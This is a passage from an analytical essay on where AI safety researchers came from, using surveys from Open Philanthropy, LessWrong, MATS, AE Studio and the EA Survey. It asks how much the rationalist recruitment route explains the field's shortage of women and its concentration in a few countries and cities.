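| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| (LessWrong itself, within Lightcone) | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky, Lightcone and Alexander have 61 mentions between them. These came from at least 37 people, or 11 per cent of the 329, if everyone who named Lightcone or Alexander also named Yudkowsky, and at most 61 people, or about 19 per cent, if no one named more than one of the three. Adding the seven people who named ESPR, a European summer camp on rationality, would raise the maximum to just under 21 per cent. CFAR came fourth in 2020 by number of unprompted mentions, but it is missing from the funder's published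 list of common influences for 2023, which goes down to five mentions.

This ceiling applies only to three named influences, not to the whole rationalist route, which also includes events and friends. Someone whose rationalist housemate talked them into the field may well have named the housemate. People also forget influences or credit the most recent one. Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school, but he did not expect human-level AI any time soon until he encountered the idea again through EA around 2020, during a physics doctorate in Queensland. He could reasonably count as a recruit of either community.

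Even so, a route of roughly this size can explain only a limited gap on its own. Suppose that a fifth of a field came through rationalist writing and none of them were women, while women made up 30 per cent of everyone else. The whole field would still be 24 per cent women, a difference of six percentage points. Critics who blame the route for a bigger gap need to show that its share used to be much larger, or that its early recruits influenced how the field chose everybody else.

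### The people the funder did not ask

Almost 90 per cent of the people invited in 2020 replied, so their answers are a good guide to the views of those on the list, but the list was selective. Open Philanthropy chose well-connected advisers, some of whom worked for organisations that the survey asked about. It also wanted respondents who knew EA ideas well or had a strong tie to somebody in the community. A professor who studied the reliability of neural networks and had never met an effective altruist would probably not have been invited. If such people count as AI safety researchers, the surveys probably overstate how much of the field came through the rationalist or EA communities.

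The survey's figures also leave out much of the founding generation. The foundation cared most about which efforts had worked recently, so in 2020 it looked for people whose careers it had come to see as more promising since mid-2017. Someone who had moved into the house in Santa Clara in 2009 and had been a respected researcher for years did not fit. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018. People who joined before then had far fewer ways into the field, and rationalist writing very likely brought in a larger share of them, but how much larger is a guess.

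Technical researchers may also differ from the policy staff, biosecurity specialists and organisers in the same sample. If half of the 329 respondents in 2023 did technical work, and all 61 possible rationalist readers were among them, those readers would make up at most 37 per cent of the technical researchers. Assuming that all 61 did technical work is extreme, but rationalist readers do lean towards technical fields. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 58 per cent of those who gave a profession worked or studied in computing, including 15 per cent in AI.

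Nonlinear, a small organisation in the EA community, interviewed eleven AI safety researchers about their careers. All eleven were at least somewhat familiar with EA or rationalism, and most were active in one or the other. This is not strong evidence that they entered the field through rationalism, because anybody who has spent years in AI safety will have run into both communities, however they arrived. Nonlinear singles out two influences, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the writing of 80,000 Hours, with three mentions each.

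At least four of the eleven had read rationalist material, or knew of the community, before they started safety work. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list around 2003. He chose his university courses with existential risk in mind, and later gave up a doctorate after becoming an SIAI fellow. William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and EA material while studying computer science, but spent a year and a half at Google before moving to safety. Alex Turner, whom the Long-Term Future Fund backed in 2019, read HPMOR in 2016, but it was *Superintelligence* that convinced him a year later that AI safety was a big problem.

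Others had little to do with rationalist writing at first. Ondrej Bajgar read an article about AI on the blog Wait But Why. He then worked on machine learning at IBM, where he gradually came to worry that people at the big AI conferences were paying little attention to long-term effects. Ethan Perez had competed in mathematics at school and found machine learning through 80,000 Hours.

Nonlinear warns that these people are not a random sample, and even a random sample of eleven would leave plenty of doubt. If a quarter of all researchers knew nothing of either community, such a sample would include none of them about 4 per cent of the time. So if a random sample of eleven included no such outsiders, we could rule out that they were a large share of researchers, but not that they were a fifth.

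LessWrong's census surveys the site's readers and provides little information about what they went on to do. Of the roughly 260 people who told the 2024 census how they had found the site, 21.9 per cent came through HPMOR, 17.3 per cent through a link on one of Alexander's blogs, 12.7 per cent through a friend, and only 5 per cent through EA sites. Of the 42 who had arrived within the past year, nine came through Alexander's blogs and eight through HPMOR, which Yudkowsky had finished publishing nearly a decade earlier.

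These figures show that the novel was still bringing people to the forum, but not that it was still bringing them to AI safety, since most readers never work in the field. The census also shrank, from 3,083 responses in 2016 to 279 in 2024 (92 per cent of them from people assigned male at birth). The organiser put less effort into publicising it in 2024, so the drop does not mean that the readership fell by nine-tenths.

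### Newer ways in

Organised training for AI safety is recent. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of seventeen programmes by an evaluation specialist new to the field, found that the oldest, AI Safety Camp, began in 2018 and that most last less than six months.

Several training programmes have since grown very quickly. BlueDot Impact's free online courses grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021, according to its *About us* page. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total has passed 10,000, including people who took courses on AI governance and biosecurity. Far fewer people get a place on a full-time fellowship. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists a record 74 participants in its three-month programme, which prepares people for work on AI governance.

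Applications to MATS have risen unevenly. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 applications for cohort 6, 878 for cohort 7 and 2,210 for cohort 10, which ran in summer 2026. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year.

People often read blogs and take courses, and a course may only speed up someone who was already heading into AI safety, so it would be wrong to conclude that courses have replaced blogs. Of the people who took BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 123 were later working on AI safety more or less full-time, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the 123 would not be doing so without the course, and that it helped another 85 find useful work sooner. Something else had already interested those 85 in AI safety, presumably a blog or a novel for some of them.

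The clearest sign that a smaller share now comes through rationalist writing is in data on effective altruists in general. In the 2014 EA Survey, 39 per cent of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, the most common source. By 2024 LessWrong's share was below 10 per cent, while that of 80,000 Hours had risen from between 3 and 5 per cent to almost 16. LessWrong's influence on people who had already heard of EA has declined less. In 2014, 44 per cent said it had been important in getting them involved. That figure fell to around 20 per cent by 2017 and has stayed there since.

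Such numbers depend heavily on who advertises the survey. Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, introduced 8.4 per cent of the 2024 respondents to EA. The figure drops to 4.6 per cent without the people who reached the survey through the blog.

Lightcone reported in 2024 that activity on LessWrong had grown four- or fivefold since 2017, to about twice its earlier peak, although many measures of activity had peaked in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. So if the rationalist share of new researchers is falling, it is probably because other routes have grown faster. The whole field grew from about 400 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, and much of the increase was in policy and other non-technical work.

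When a field grows that much, the share of researchers who came through rationalist writing can fall even as more keep arriving that way. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40 per cent of the 400 came through rationalist writing, that 10 per cent of the next 700 did, and that nobody left. The number of rationalist recruits would rise from 160 to 230, while their share of the field would fall from 40 per cent to 21.

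So the share is probably falling, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have published figures comparable to the 2023 survey's for people who entered in 2025 or 2026, and AI companies do not seem to report how their safety staff first came to the subject. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* comes fairly close, since it covers applicants' earlier involvement in AI safety, but it counts only courses, programmes and organisations, not what applicants read as teenagers.

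The newer routes are not necessarily broader either. In the 2020 survey, Rose found that four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received between 40 and 55 per cent of the credit respondents gave to EA groups. Recruiting students at universities like these instead of readers of a fan-fiction novel would have changed who joined the field without obviously widening the range of people it reached.

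### The influence of early recruits

In an appeal for funding, Lightcone Infrastructure said that basically everyone then working on existential risk from AI had had their strategy "majorly influenced" by its work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Only 15 of the 329 people in the 2023 survey named Lightcone among their top four influences. Both could be true, since a researcher can join the field through a university group and then spend years reading arguments on LessWrong. But an organisation asking for money has a strong incentive to overstate its influence, and traffic figures can't show whose plans it changed.

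The 2020 survey offers a partial test of whether rationalist writing recruited a few people of outsized importance. Open Philanthropy and its advisers gave each respondent a confidential weight for how much good they expected that person's career to do. People who had been in the work longer tended to get higher weights. If rationalist writing had recruited such important people, it should have done noticeably better in the weighted results. For the most part, Open Philanthropy found that whatever had helped many people had also helped a large share of the people it rated highly. Of the handful of exceptions, it names only OpenAI, whose employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

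That is some evidence against the idea of a small rationalist elite, at least among people who rose between 2015 and 2020. But the weights were one funder's guesses about the future, and the survey largely missed the founders, for whom the idea is most plausible.

Early recruits can also influence who gets in after them, but personal endorsements may count for less than they did in 2019. By summer 2026, MATS was using a language model to screen applications and score them against set criteria before mentors ranked any candidates. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 126 offers from 2,203 unique applications. The scoring cut about 60 per cent of those who had passed the initial screen, so most rejected applicants never reached a mentor who might recognise their name.

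Applicants to MATS with longer records of AI safety activities had surprisingly little advantage. MATS compared applicants whom mentors ranked highly enough for an offer or the waiting list with those ranked lower. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the higher-ranked applicant would have the longer record about 53 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

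Agreement with MATS about the dangers of AI was a better predictor. MATS asked applicants to put risks from AI in order and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 per cent of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications. Good applicants may simply understand the subject better, and the score was not part of the formula for the largest track. Still, applicants who had never read LessWrong stood a better chance if they saw the risks much as the programme did.

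## Is the shortage of women due to the rationalist route?

The rationalist route probably made AI safety's shortage of women worse, but most of today's shortage would exist without it. Women make up about 12 per cent of LessWrong's readers and about 24 per cent of people earning computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada. A field that recruits from LessWrong therefore draws on a pool with about half the share of women. But by 2023, too few recruits seem to have come through rationalist writing to change women's share of the field by more than a few percentage points. The effect was probably much larger in the field's early years, when the route supplied a far larger share of recruits.

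### LessWrong's readers

A volunteer who helps organise rationalist meetups runs LessWrong's unofficial census, which anyone with the link can fill in. In the 2024 round, which was open for 33 days, 273 people stated a gender. Of these, 220 (80.6 per cent) were cisgender men, meaning men recorded as male at birth. Another 18 (6.6 per cent) were cisgender women, 14 (5.1 per cent) were transgender women, 10 (3.7 per cent) were non-binary and two were transgender men. The other nine gave a different answer.

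Most surveys have a single category for women, so the comparable LessWrong figure is 32 women out of 273, or 11.7 per cent. Using only the 6.6 per cent would understate the share of women by almost half.

Even a random sample of this size could only place the share of women between about 8 and 16 per cent, and this sample was not random. In 2023, when twice as many people took the census, women were 15.5 per cent of those who stated a gender. The drop may be due to chance, but it may also reflect who responded, since 52 per cent of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census, against 31 per cent the year before. Repeat respondents may well be more male than newcomers.

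Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a much larger survey because every subscriber gets an email about it. In the 2025 edition, 12.1 per cent of respondents gave their sex as female. The census organiser published that figure in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, treating either readership as a fair stand-in for the rationalist community, and added that meetups also seemed to be 80 to 90 per cent men. The organiser warned that AI had written much of the code for the analysis, but a simple count of men and women is hard to get wrong.

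The readership used to be even more male. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* reports that women were 8.4 per cent of the 1,090 respondents, about three times their share in 2009. Only 166 people answered in 2009, so perhaps five of them were women. In *2022 Survey Results*, a census with 186 respondents, cisgender and transgender women together made up about 13 per cent. The share seems to have risen early on and then stayed between about 12 and 16 per cent.

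The large share of LessWrong readers in computing explains only some of the shortage of women. In 2024, 58 per cent of readers worked or studied in computing. If women made up 24 per cent of that group, as they do among new computer science doctorates, and half of the other readers, the readership would be about 35 per cent women, three times what the census found. Even if every reader were a computer scientist, we would expect twice the share of women that LessWrong had.

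So something about LessWrong, or about the sort of person who enjoys it, filters out women more strongly than computing does. Other forums where strangers argue about mathematics or programming might be just as male, in which case the cause would be the format more than the philosophy. Either way, a field that recruits its researchers from such a forum will find mostly men.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

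In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports almost nine men for each woman among the alignment researchers and about two men for each woman among the effective altruists.

A ratio of nine to one means that about 10 per cent of respondents, or a dozen people, were women. Even if AE Studio had picked its respondents at random, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. But the company found virtually all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so researchers at universities or AI companies who never looked at either site were unlikely to see the survey. If women were more common among those researchers, the survey exaggerated the imbalance.

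There is some evidence that recruiting through forums did not greatly exaggerate the shortage of women. AE Studio recruited effective altruists through the same two forums as alignment researchers, the EA Forum and LessWrong, and about a third of the effective altruists were women. That is a larger share than in the 2024 EA Survey, where 26.3 per cent of the 2,078 respondents were women and 68.8 per cent were men. But the effective altruists may have come mainly from the EA Forum and the alignment researchers mainly from LessWrong, and AE Studio does not report how many came from each.

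One reader abandoned the questionnaire partway through and predicted that it would attract junior people with time on their hands. AE Studio answered that about 80 per cent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. These facts suggest that the respondents were real alignment researchers, but they do not show that the proportion of women in the sample matched that in the field.

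AE Studio remarked that the ratio would be familiar to people in engineering, but it found a lower share of women in alignment than there is among new American doctorates in mechanical or aerospace engineering. WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024) lists American fields in which women earned less than a third of the doctorates in 2023. Women earned 17.7 per cent in mechanical engineering and 16.3 per cent in aerospace engineering. The lowest share on the list, 14.1 per cent in biblical studies, was also higher than the share AE Studio found in alignment. AE Studio recommended a deliberate effort to recruit well-qualified women.

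### Applicants to MATS

Newcomers appear in applications to training programmes before they appear in surveys of working researchers. At MATS, women rose from 18 per cent of applicants in winter 2023–24 (4.6 men for each woman) to 28 per cent in summer 2024 (2.6 men for each woman). MATS thought this might reflect a large recent change in who was entering the field.

The figure for summer 2024 is less reliable than the one before it. MATS left that cohort out of its later analysis, saying it had not collected demographic information. Elsewhere it mentions 719 people who stated a gender when applying for that summer or the following winter, out of about 2,060 completed applications. However MATS calculated the ratio, it probably left out many applicants.

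The later cohorts are better documented. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the numbers of men, women and non-binary people who applied and who "passed", meaning that mentors ranked them well enough for a place or the waiting list. For cohorts 7 and 8, MATS approximated that standard. The shares of women below are calculated from those numbers.

| Cohort | Applicants who stated a gender | Women | Women who passed | Men who passed |
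|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort, but judging by MATS's totals for completed applications, about four applicants in ten did not state a gender. In cohort 10, 837 applicants did not. If none of them were women, women would be 19 per cent of all applicants instead of 31. That is very unlikely, but a modest difference in men's and women's willingness to answer could account for some of the rise.

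The pass rates show no consistent disadvantage for women. They did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two, by small margins for groups this size. Across all four, 77 of 989 women (7.8 per cent) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2 per cent) passed, so a woman was about 95 per cent as likely to pass as a man. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio is roughly 74 to 123 per cent, which rules out a severe bias but not a moderate one in either direction. Whatever keeps women out of AI safety mostly takes effect before they apply to MATS.

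Doctoral programmes look similar in this respect. In the 2025 survey of North American computing departments by the Computing Research Association (CRA), women were 24 per cent of applicants whose gender the departments knew and 26 per cent of those they accepted. The two figures come from slightly different sets of departments.

In cohort 10, MATS stopped letting each mentor's group review its own applicants from the start, and moved to a more centralised process that partly concealed applicants' identities. If prejudice among mentors had been holding women back, this concealment should have helped them. Women's pass rate fell from 10.2 to 7.0 per cent between cohorts 9 and 10, while men's fell from 9.3 to 8.3. The difference between those two falls could easily be due to chance, and MATS saw no dramatic shift. Women had been passing at about the same rate as men before the change, so there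 was little gap to close. A programme where women had been doing badly would provide a better test.

The rise in women applying may also reflect a change in applicants' research interests. Among the 719 people who had stated a gender, MATS found that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) skewed most towards men and AI governance most towards women. MATS suggested that this came from people's backgrounds, since men are about 80 per cent of software engineers and physicists while women are about 60 per cent of people in the humanities. A fellowship that takes more policy applicants will therefore get more women, even if interpretability remains as male as before. MATS doesn't break down women's share of applicants by research track, so the rise from 24 to 31 per cent is weak evidence of any change in technical alignment.

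In winter 2023–24, MATS had twelve male mentors for each female mentor, so women were about 8 per cent of mentors, compared with about 20 per cent of fellows. MATS gave no head count for the mentors, and a few appointments can change such a ratio considerably. Still, mentors tend to have entered the field earlier than their fellows, and the ratio is consistent with a field that had very few women early on.

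Senior people in most technical fields are more often men, but the gap between MATS's fellows and mentors is much larger than the one between first and last authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026), which allows a rough comparison, covers 15,337 papers from three leading conferences between 1979 and 2021. Women were first authors of 23.2 per cent of them and last authors, usually the most senior position, of 21.7 per cent. MATS's larger gap may be partly due to women leaving AI safety, and partly to how the field recruited in the 2010s.

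### Women in computer science and machine learning

To judge how far recruitment narrowed AI safety, we have to choose a pool of potential recruits to compare the field with. The best-counted candidate is people earning American doctorates in computer science. Women earned 23.8 per cent of the 1,772 awarded in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. CRA, which also counts Canadian universities, found almost the same share for 2025, with 414 women among the 1,757 new doctors whose gender it knew. Women's share of the degrees had hardly moved in five years, and it is unlikely to rise sharply soon, because women were also 24 per cent of students starting a computer science doctorate in 2025.

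Narrower fields close to AI safety have a slightly smaller share of women. In 2023, women earned 20.4 per cent of American doctorates in artificial intelligence, 20.9 per cent in mathematics and 21.2 per cent in physics, according to WIA Report.

Counts of authors vary more, partly because they rely on guessing each author's gender from a name. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that women were about 29 per cent of authors in natural language processing. This is higher than the 23.2 per cent of first authors above, but the two figures cover different periods and count different things. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that women were first authors of only 13.9 per cent of papers at a Brazilian AI conference from 2015 to 2025, among names that a language model could classify. The yearly figure rose from 8.2 per cent in 2022 to 21.8 per cent in 2023,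 then was 10.6 per cent in 2025, so a single year at one conference is weak evidence.

The table below compares several groups with new computer science PhDs, who are treated here as the recruitment pool. The last column divides the number of women per hundred men in each group by the number among new computer science PhDs. For people who have entered AI safety, this ratio is an estimate of *r* in the algebra on recruitment pools, where *r* is how likely a woman in the pool is to enter the field compared with a man.

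| Group | Women per 100 men | Compared with computer science |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 8 | 0.3 |
| AE Studio's alignment researchers, 2024 | 11 | 0.4 |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 14 | 0.5 |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 22 | 0.7 |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 25 | 0.8 |
| New computer science doctorates, 2025 | 31 | 1 |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 38 | 1.2 |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 47 | 1.5 |

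Among established alignment researchers around 2024, the shortage of women appears to be too large to explain by the pool of people with the usual training. A woman with that training seems to have been less than half as likely as a man with it to be one of these researchers. If the pool explained the shortage, *r* would be close to 1, but even the top of the range for AE Studio's sample, about 17 per cent women, would put it at only about 0.7. The pool explanation fits applicants to MATS in 2026 much better, and if anything the field now attracts more women than computer science does.

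The comparison depends on the pool, though, and using computer science as the benchmark makes the share of women look better than it should in any programme that also takes policy people. Women earned 76.6 per cent of American doctorates in psychology in 2023. If AI safety had recruited heavily among psychologists from the beginning, a 31 per cent share of women would look like a poor result.

### How much the route can explain

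Nobody appears to have published a comparison of researchers who came to AI safety through rationalist writing with colleagues who didn't, so the closest substitute is a calculation from the two readerships.

Suppose that a share *s* of new researchers come by a route that is 12 per cent women, like LessWrong, and everyone else by routes that are 27 per cent women. The second number lies between the EA Survey's 26 per cent and the 29 per cent of women among MATS applicants over cohorts 7 to 10. Women's share of all new researchers is then

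0.12*s* + 0.27(1 − *s*).

Women make up 24 per cent of the field when *s*, the share of the field that comes through rationalist writing, is 0.2, and 15 per cent when *s* is 0.8. Each 0.1 increase in *s* lowers women's share by 1.5 percentage points.

The lower value of *s* is close to the upper bound of 19 per cent from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. If the rationalist route supplies a fifth of entrants, it lowers women's share of the field by three percentage points, from 27 to 24 per cent. Technical researchers may have come that way more often. On the most extreme reading of the same survey, 37 per cent of them did, which would lower women's share to about 21 per cent. Without the rationalist route, a field like this would still be nearly three-quarters male.

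Nobody knows *s* for the early field, but 0.8 is a reasonable guess for the years when LessWrong readers were moving into the house in Santa Clara. At that value, the rationalist route lowers the share of women by twelve percentage points. If women are 8.4 per cent of the readership, as they were in 2011, instead of 12 per cent, the reduction is about fifteen points and the field is about 12 per cent women. That is roughly the share AE Studio found among working alignment researchers in 2024, and it is higher than the share among MATS's mentors.

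With *s* at 0.8 and women at 15 per cent, the field is 35 percentage points short of an equal balance. If everyone had come through the other routes, where women make up 27 per cent, it would still be 23 points short. So about a third of the early shortfall would be due to the rationalist route, and two-thirds to whatever keeps women scarce elsewhere. With *s* at 0.2, the route's part falls to about an eighth. On these figures, critics who hold LessWrong responsible for most of the missing women overstate its effect, even for 2010.

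The calculation cannot explain AE Studio's figure of 10 per cent, because any mixture of 12 and 27 per cent must fall between the two. The mismatch may be chance, since the sample included only a dozen women. Another possibility is that women who read LessWrong are less likely than men to go into research. In the 2024 EA Survey, 20.2 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women said that research was their main way of having an impact. If LessWrong's readers differ in the same way, a readership that is 12 per cent women would produce researchers who are about 9 per cent women, close to AE Studio's result.

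That result would then have one of two explanations. Nearly all of AE Studio's respondents may have come through rationalist writing, which is possible given where the company looked for them. Or the share of women among people who entered technical alignment by other routes may also have been far below 27 per cent, because much of the increase in women in the field has been in governance. I know of no figure that would show which explanation is right, and the blogs' responsibility for the shortage would be quite different under each.

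### Women who never applied

All of this assumes that what happened among rationalists affected only the people who came through them, but their reputation could also deter people outside the community. A woman doing a doctorate in machine learning might have no interest in LessWrong and still decide against AI safety because of what she has heard about the people in the field. She would be missing from the 27 per cent, and the calculation would wrongly attribute her absence to the pool.

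To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other routes are 27 per cent women but would have been 32 per cent without the field's reputation. With a fifth of entrants coming from rationalist writing, the field is still 24 per cent women. But the community has now lowered that share by eight percentage points instead of three, and five of those eight come from women who were put off by the field's reputation and never read a rationalist blog.

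MATS's pass rates cover only people who applied, so they cannot show whether a bad reputation kept women from applying. The rise in women applying is mildly reassuring, but it might have been steeper without that reputation. The EA Survey has a similar limitation. Women make up a higher share of people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined earlier, but the survey's analysts point out that this could reflect either better recruitment or women leaving at a higher rate.

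Women who finished a doctorate in machine learning, considered safety work and chose something else could help explain the shortage, but nobody seems to have asked them why. Their reasons might have to do with the rationalist community in Berkeley, or with pay, location or a dull job interview.

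## Where recruits came from and what they had studied

Rationalist communities recruited AI safety researchers from LessWrong's readers, who are mostly white, live in rich countries and work with computers. Much of this narrowness came from the AI industry, which is concentrated around San Francisco and hires many programmers. The community made it worse by settling in Berkeley, funding people based on their reputations there, and valuing mathematics and raw intelligence well above training in law, history or sociology.

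### Country and race

Of the 274 people who named a country in LessWrong's 2024 census, 135 (49.3 per cent) named the United States, 6.9 per cent the United Kingdom and 6.6 per cent Canada. Together with Australia and New Zealand, these countries accounted for two-thirds of the total. Only three people (1.1 per cent) named India, and China had too few respondents for the organiser to list it. The American share was similar in *2022 Survey Results*, at 51.1 per cent.

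Effective altruists are less American than rationalists. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom and 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7 per cent lived in low- and middle-income countries, which are home to more than four-fifths of the world's people. Half of that 7 per cent lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

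Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety researchers by country, so the closest substitute is a count of their articles. *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, sorts articles from 2019 to 2024 by the countries where their authors worked.

| Country | LessWrong census, 2024 | EA Survey, 2024 | AI safety articles | Highly cited AI safety articles |
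|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.3% | 34.4% | 21% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 6.9% | 13.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Canada | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3% | 4% |
| Germany | 5.8% | 7.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Australia | 2.6% | 3.9% | 2% | 4% |
| India | 1.1% | not listed | 4% | 2% |
| China | under 1% | not listed | 12% | 16% |

The article columns understate every country's share because ETO could not identify a country for some articles. Comparing only the ten countries with the most articles avoids this problem. The United States accounts for 37 per cent of their combined total and China for 21 per cent. Among LessWrong respondents from the same ten countries, about 63 per cent were American and at most 1 per cent Chinese.

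ETO counts articles rather than people, and its count is generous. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that it uses a very broad definition of AI safety and a machine-learning model that sometimes picks up the wrong articles. The count also leaves out work published only in Chinese, so the real contrast with LessWrong is probably even larger.

The drop in the American share from 30 to 21 per cent between ETO's two editions doesn't show that America lost ground, because ETO's data or methods must have changed. The previous edition attributed 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 to the United States, or roughly 13,500. The newer page lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, although output was growing fast.

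In the LessWrong census, 77.9 per cent of respondents were white and not Hispanic, 4.8 per cent East Asian and 3.7 per cent from the Indian subcontinent. Four people (1.5 per cent) were Black. The white share had been 82.7 per cent in 2022, but samples this small could differ that much by chance. In the 2025 survey of Scott Alexander's blog readers, which had 5,975 respondents, about 87 per cent were white (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Survey Results 2025*). Among effective altruists, 75 per cent were white, and the share was lower among recent joiners.

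White and Asian researchers dominate AI research, so if LessWrong's readership mirrored the field, it would have many more Asian readers. Some of the difference arises because many readers live in Europe, where the EA Survey's respondents were also overwhelmingly white. Elsey and Moss warn that their racial categories are mainly American and may not apply well elsewhere.

The evidence on people entering AI safety is even weaker. MATS tracks applicants' race, but the groups were small and many people in cohort 9 had no race recorded, so MATS could conclude little about who got in.

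### Why people gathered in a few cities

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum post, puts most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. Effective altruists in general are much more scattered. In 2024 only 6.7 per cent of those surveyed lived in London and 5.7 per cent in the Bay Area, and most lived outside the major hubs. Working on these ideas therefore seems to require a move, even though people can share them without one.

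Language narrowed the pool of potential recruits before anyone relocated. Most effective altruist material is in English, as are the Sequences. Elsey and Moss saw a possible effect of this in respondents' ages. Among countries with at least 25 respondents, four of the five with the oldest respondents were mainly English-speaking, and the fifth was the Netherlands, where people speak English very well. This may be partly because readers in those countries found the material earlier and have been involved longer.

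India has far more English speakers than New Zealand has people, but it supplied half as many LessWrong respondents. Potential recruits had to hear about the texts from someone, as well as be able to read them. English is also the working language of machine learning, so rationalists were not solely responsible for the language barrier, but they added to it by writing at length and using a private vocabulary. A doctoral student in São Paulo may read technical papers easily and still have no patience for a very long novel full of jokes about a British boarding school.

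The Bay Area also had many of the AI jobs. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* sorts the 500 highest-valued AI companies by city. San Francisco has 70, and Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara have another 52 between them, so these five cities hold nearly a quarter of the list. London has 19. Anyone who wanted to influence AI developers, or be hired by one, had good reason to move there. SIAI itself began in Georgia, and LessWrong started as a remote collaboration.

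The best evidence that this pull had little to do with rationalism is that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), based in London, opened an office in San Francisco. AISI is a state body with no attachment to Berkeley's rationalist community. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists hiring "more top talent" as one reason for the move, along with working closely with its American counterpart.

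The companies are a weaker explanation for why people chose Berkeley, which is not among the ten cities with the most companies on that list. Berkeley has a great university, and researchers there contributed to 412 of ETO's safety articles, but it also had MIRI, CFAR and the friends of people who worked there. A researcher could commute to San Francisco from many places, but people living in Berkeley heard over dinner who was hiring and which projects had money, which someone in Toronto would have heard later or not at all.

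AI safety also seems to be more geographically concentrated than the industry it recruits from. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States*, an older study, put 41 per cent of American AI employment on the West Coast and 23 per cent on the East Coast, leaving about a third inland. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Seattle, Dallas, Denver and Atlanta among cities with many technical workers but no safety hub. Complaints about insularity also extend to the wider AI industry. According to *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, the Brookings Institution scored 384 American regions before ChatGPT's release and warned that the industry risked groupthink because it had settled in so few of them.

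American visa rules exclude some recruits whom everyone involved wants. The listing for *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London as a fallback for anyone who cannot get a visa for Berkeley, where most fellows would be. A fellow in London can do good research but will meet fewer of the other fellows. Google has lawyers to handle visas for its foreign hires, and universities sponsor their doctoral students. A person living on a small personal grant usually has no employer to sponsor them, so a route that relied on such grants and on informal stays was harder for foreigners than the ordinary academic one.

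Rent is also a problem with the Bay Area rather than with rationalism, and programmes can cover it only for a while. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, which lasts about ten weeks, MATS offered $5,000 a month, housing, meals and help with immigration to Berkeley. Fellows who then look for a job nearby have to pay the rent themselves. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that people in mid-career with established lives elsewhere often cannot move, however convinced they are by the arguments. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 83 per cent of respondents had no children. People without children can usually move more easily, so a field that recruits from this community and expects people to move for work may not notice whom it is missing.

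The post recommends shared offices in more cities for local researchers, remote staff and new organisations. It also cautions that the few people who could run such an office well have other important work, and that an office in a city without safety researchers may stand empty. A new hub might also draw people away from London or the Bay and weaken the benefits of concentration. On the other hand, the post notes that the British and Californian communities already have different priorities, and argues that their disagreements improve the work of both.

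Of the barriers to recruitment, the community is most clearly responsible for grantmaking that relied on personal acquaintance. The Long-Term Future Fund's early decisions relied on endorsements from people its managers trusted, and hardly anyone in Lagos or Lima knew those people. Donors are still close to the organisations they fund. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) records the impressions of a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS. The contractor kept seeing the same names, including one person in a senior position at four organisations, and learned that frequent funders often took leadership or advisory roles in what they funded. The contractor saw nothing improper in this. Venture capitalists also sit on the boards of companies they back, so the practice may come as much from Silicon Valley as from LessWrong.

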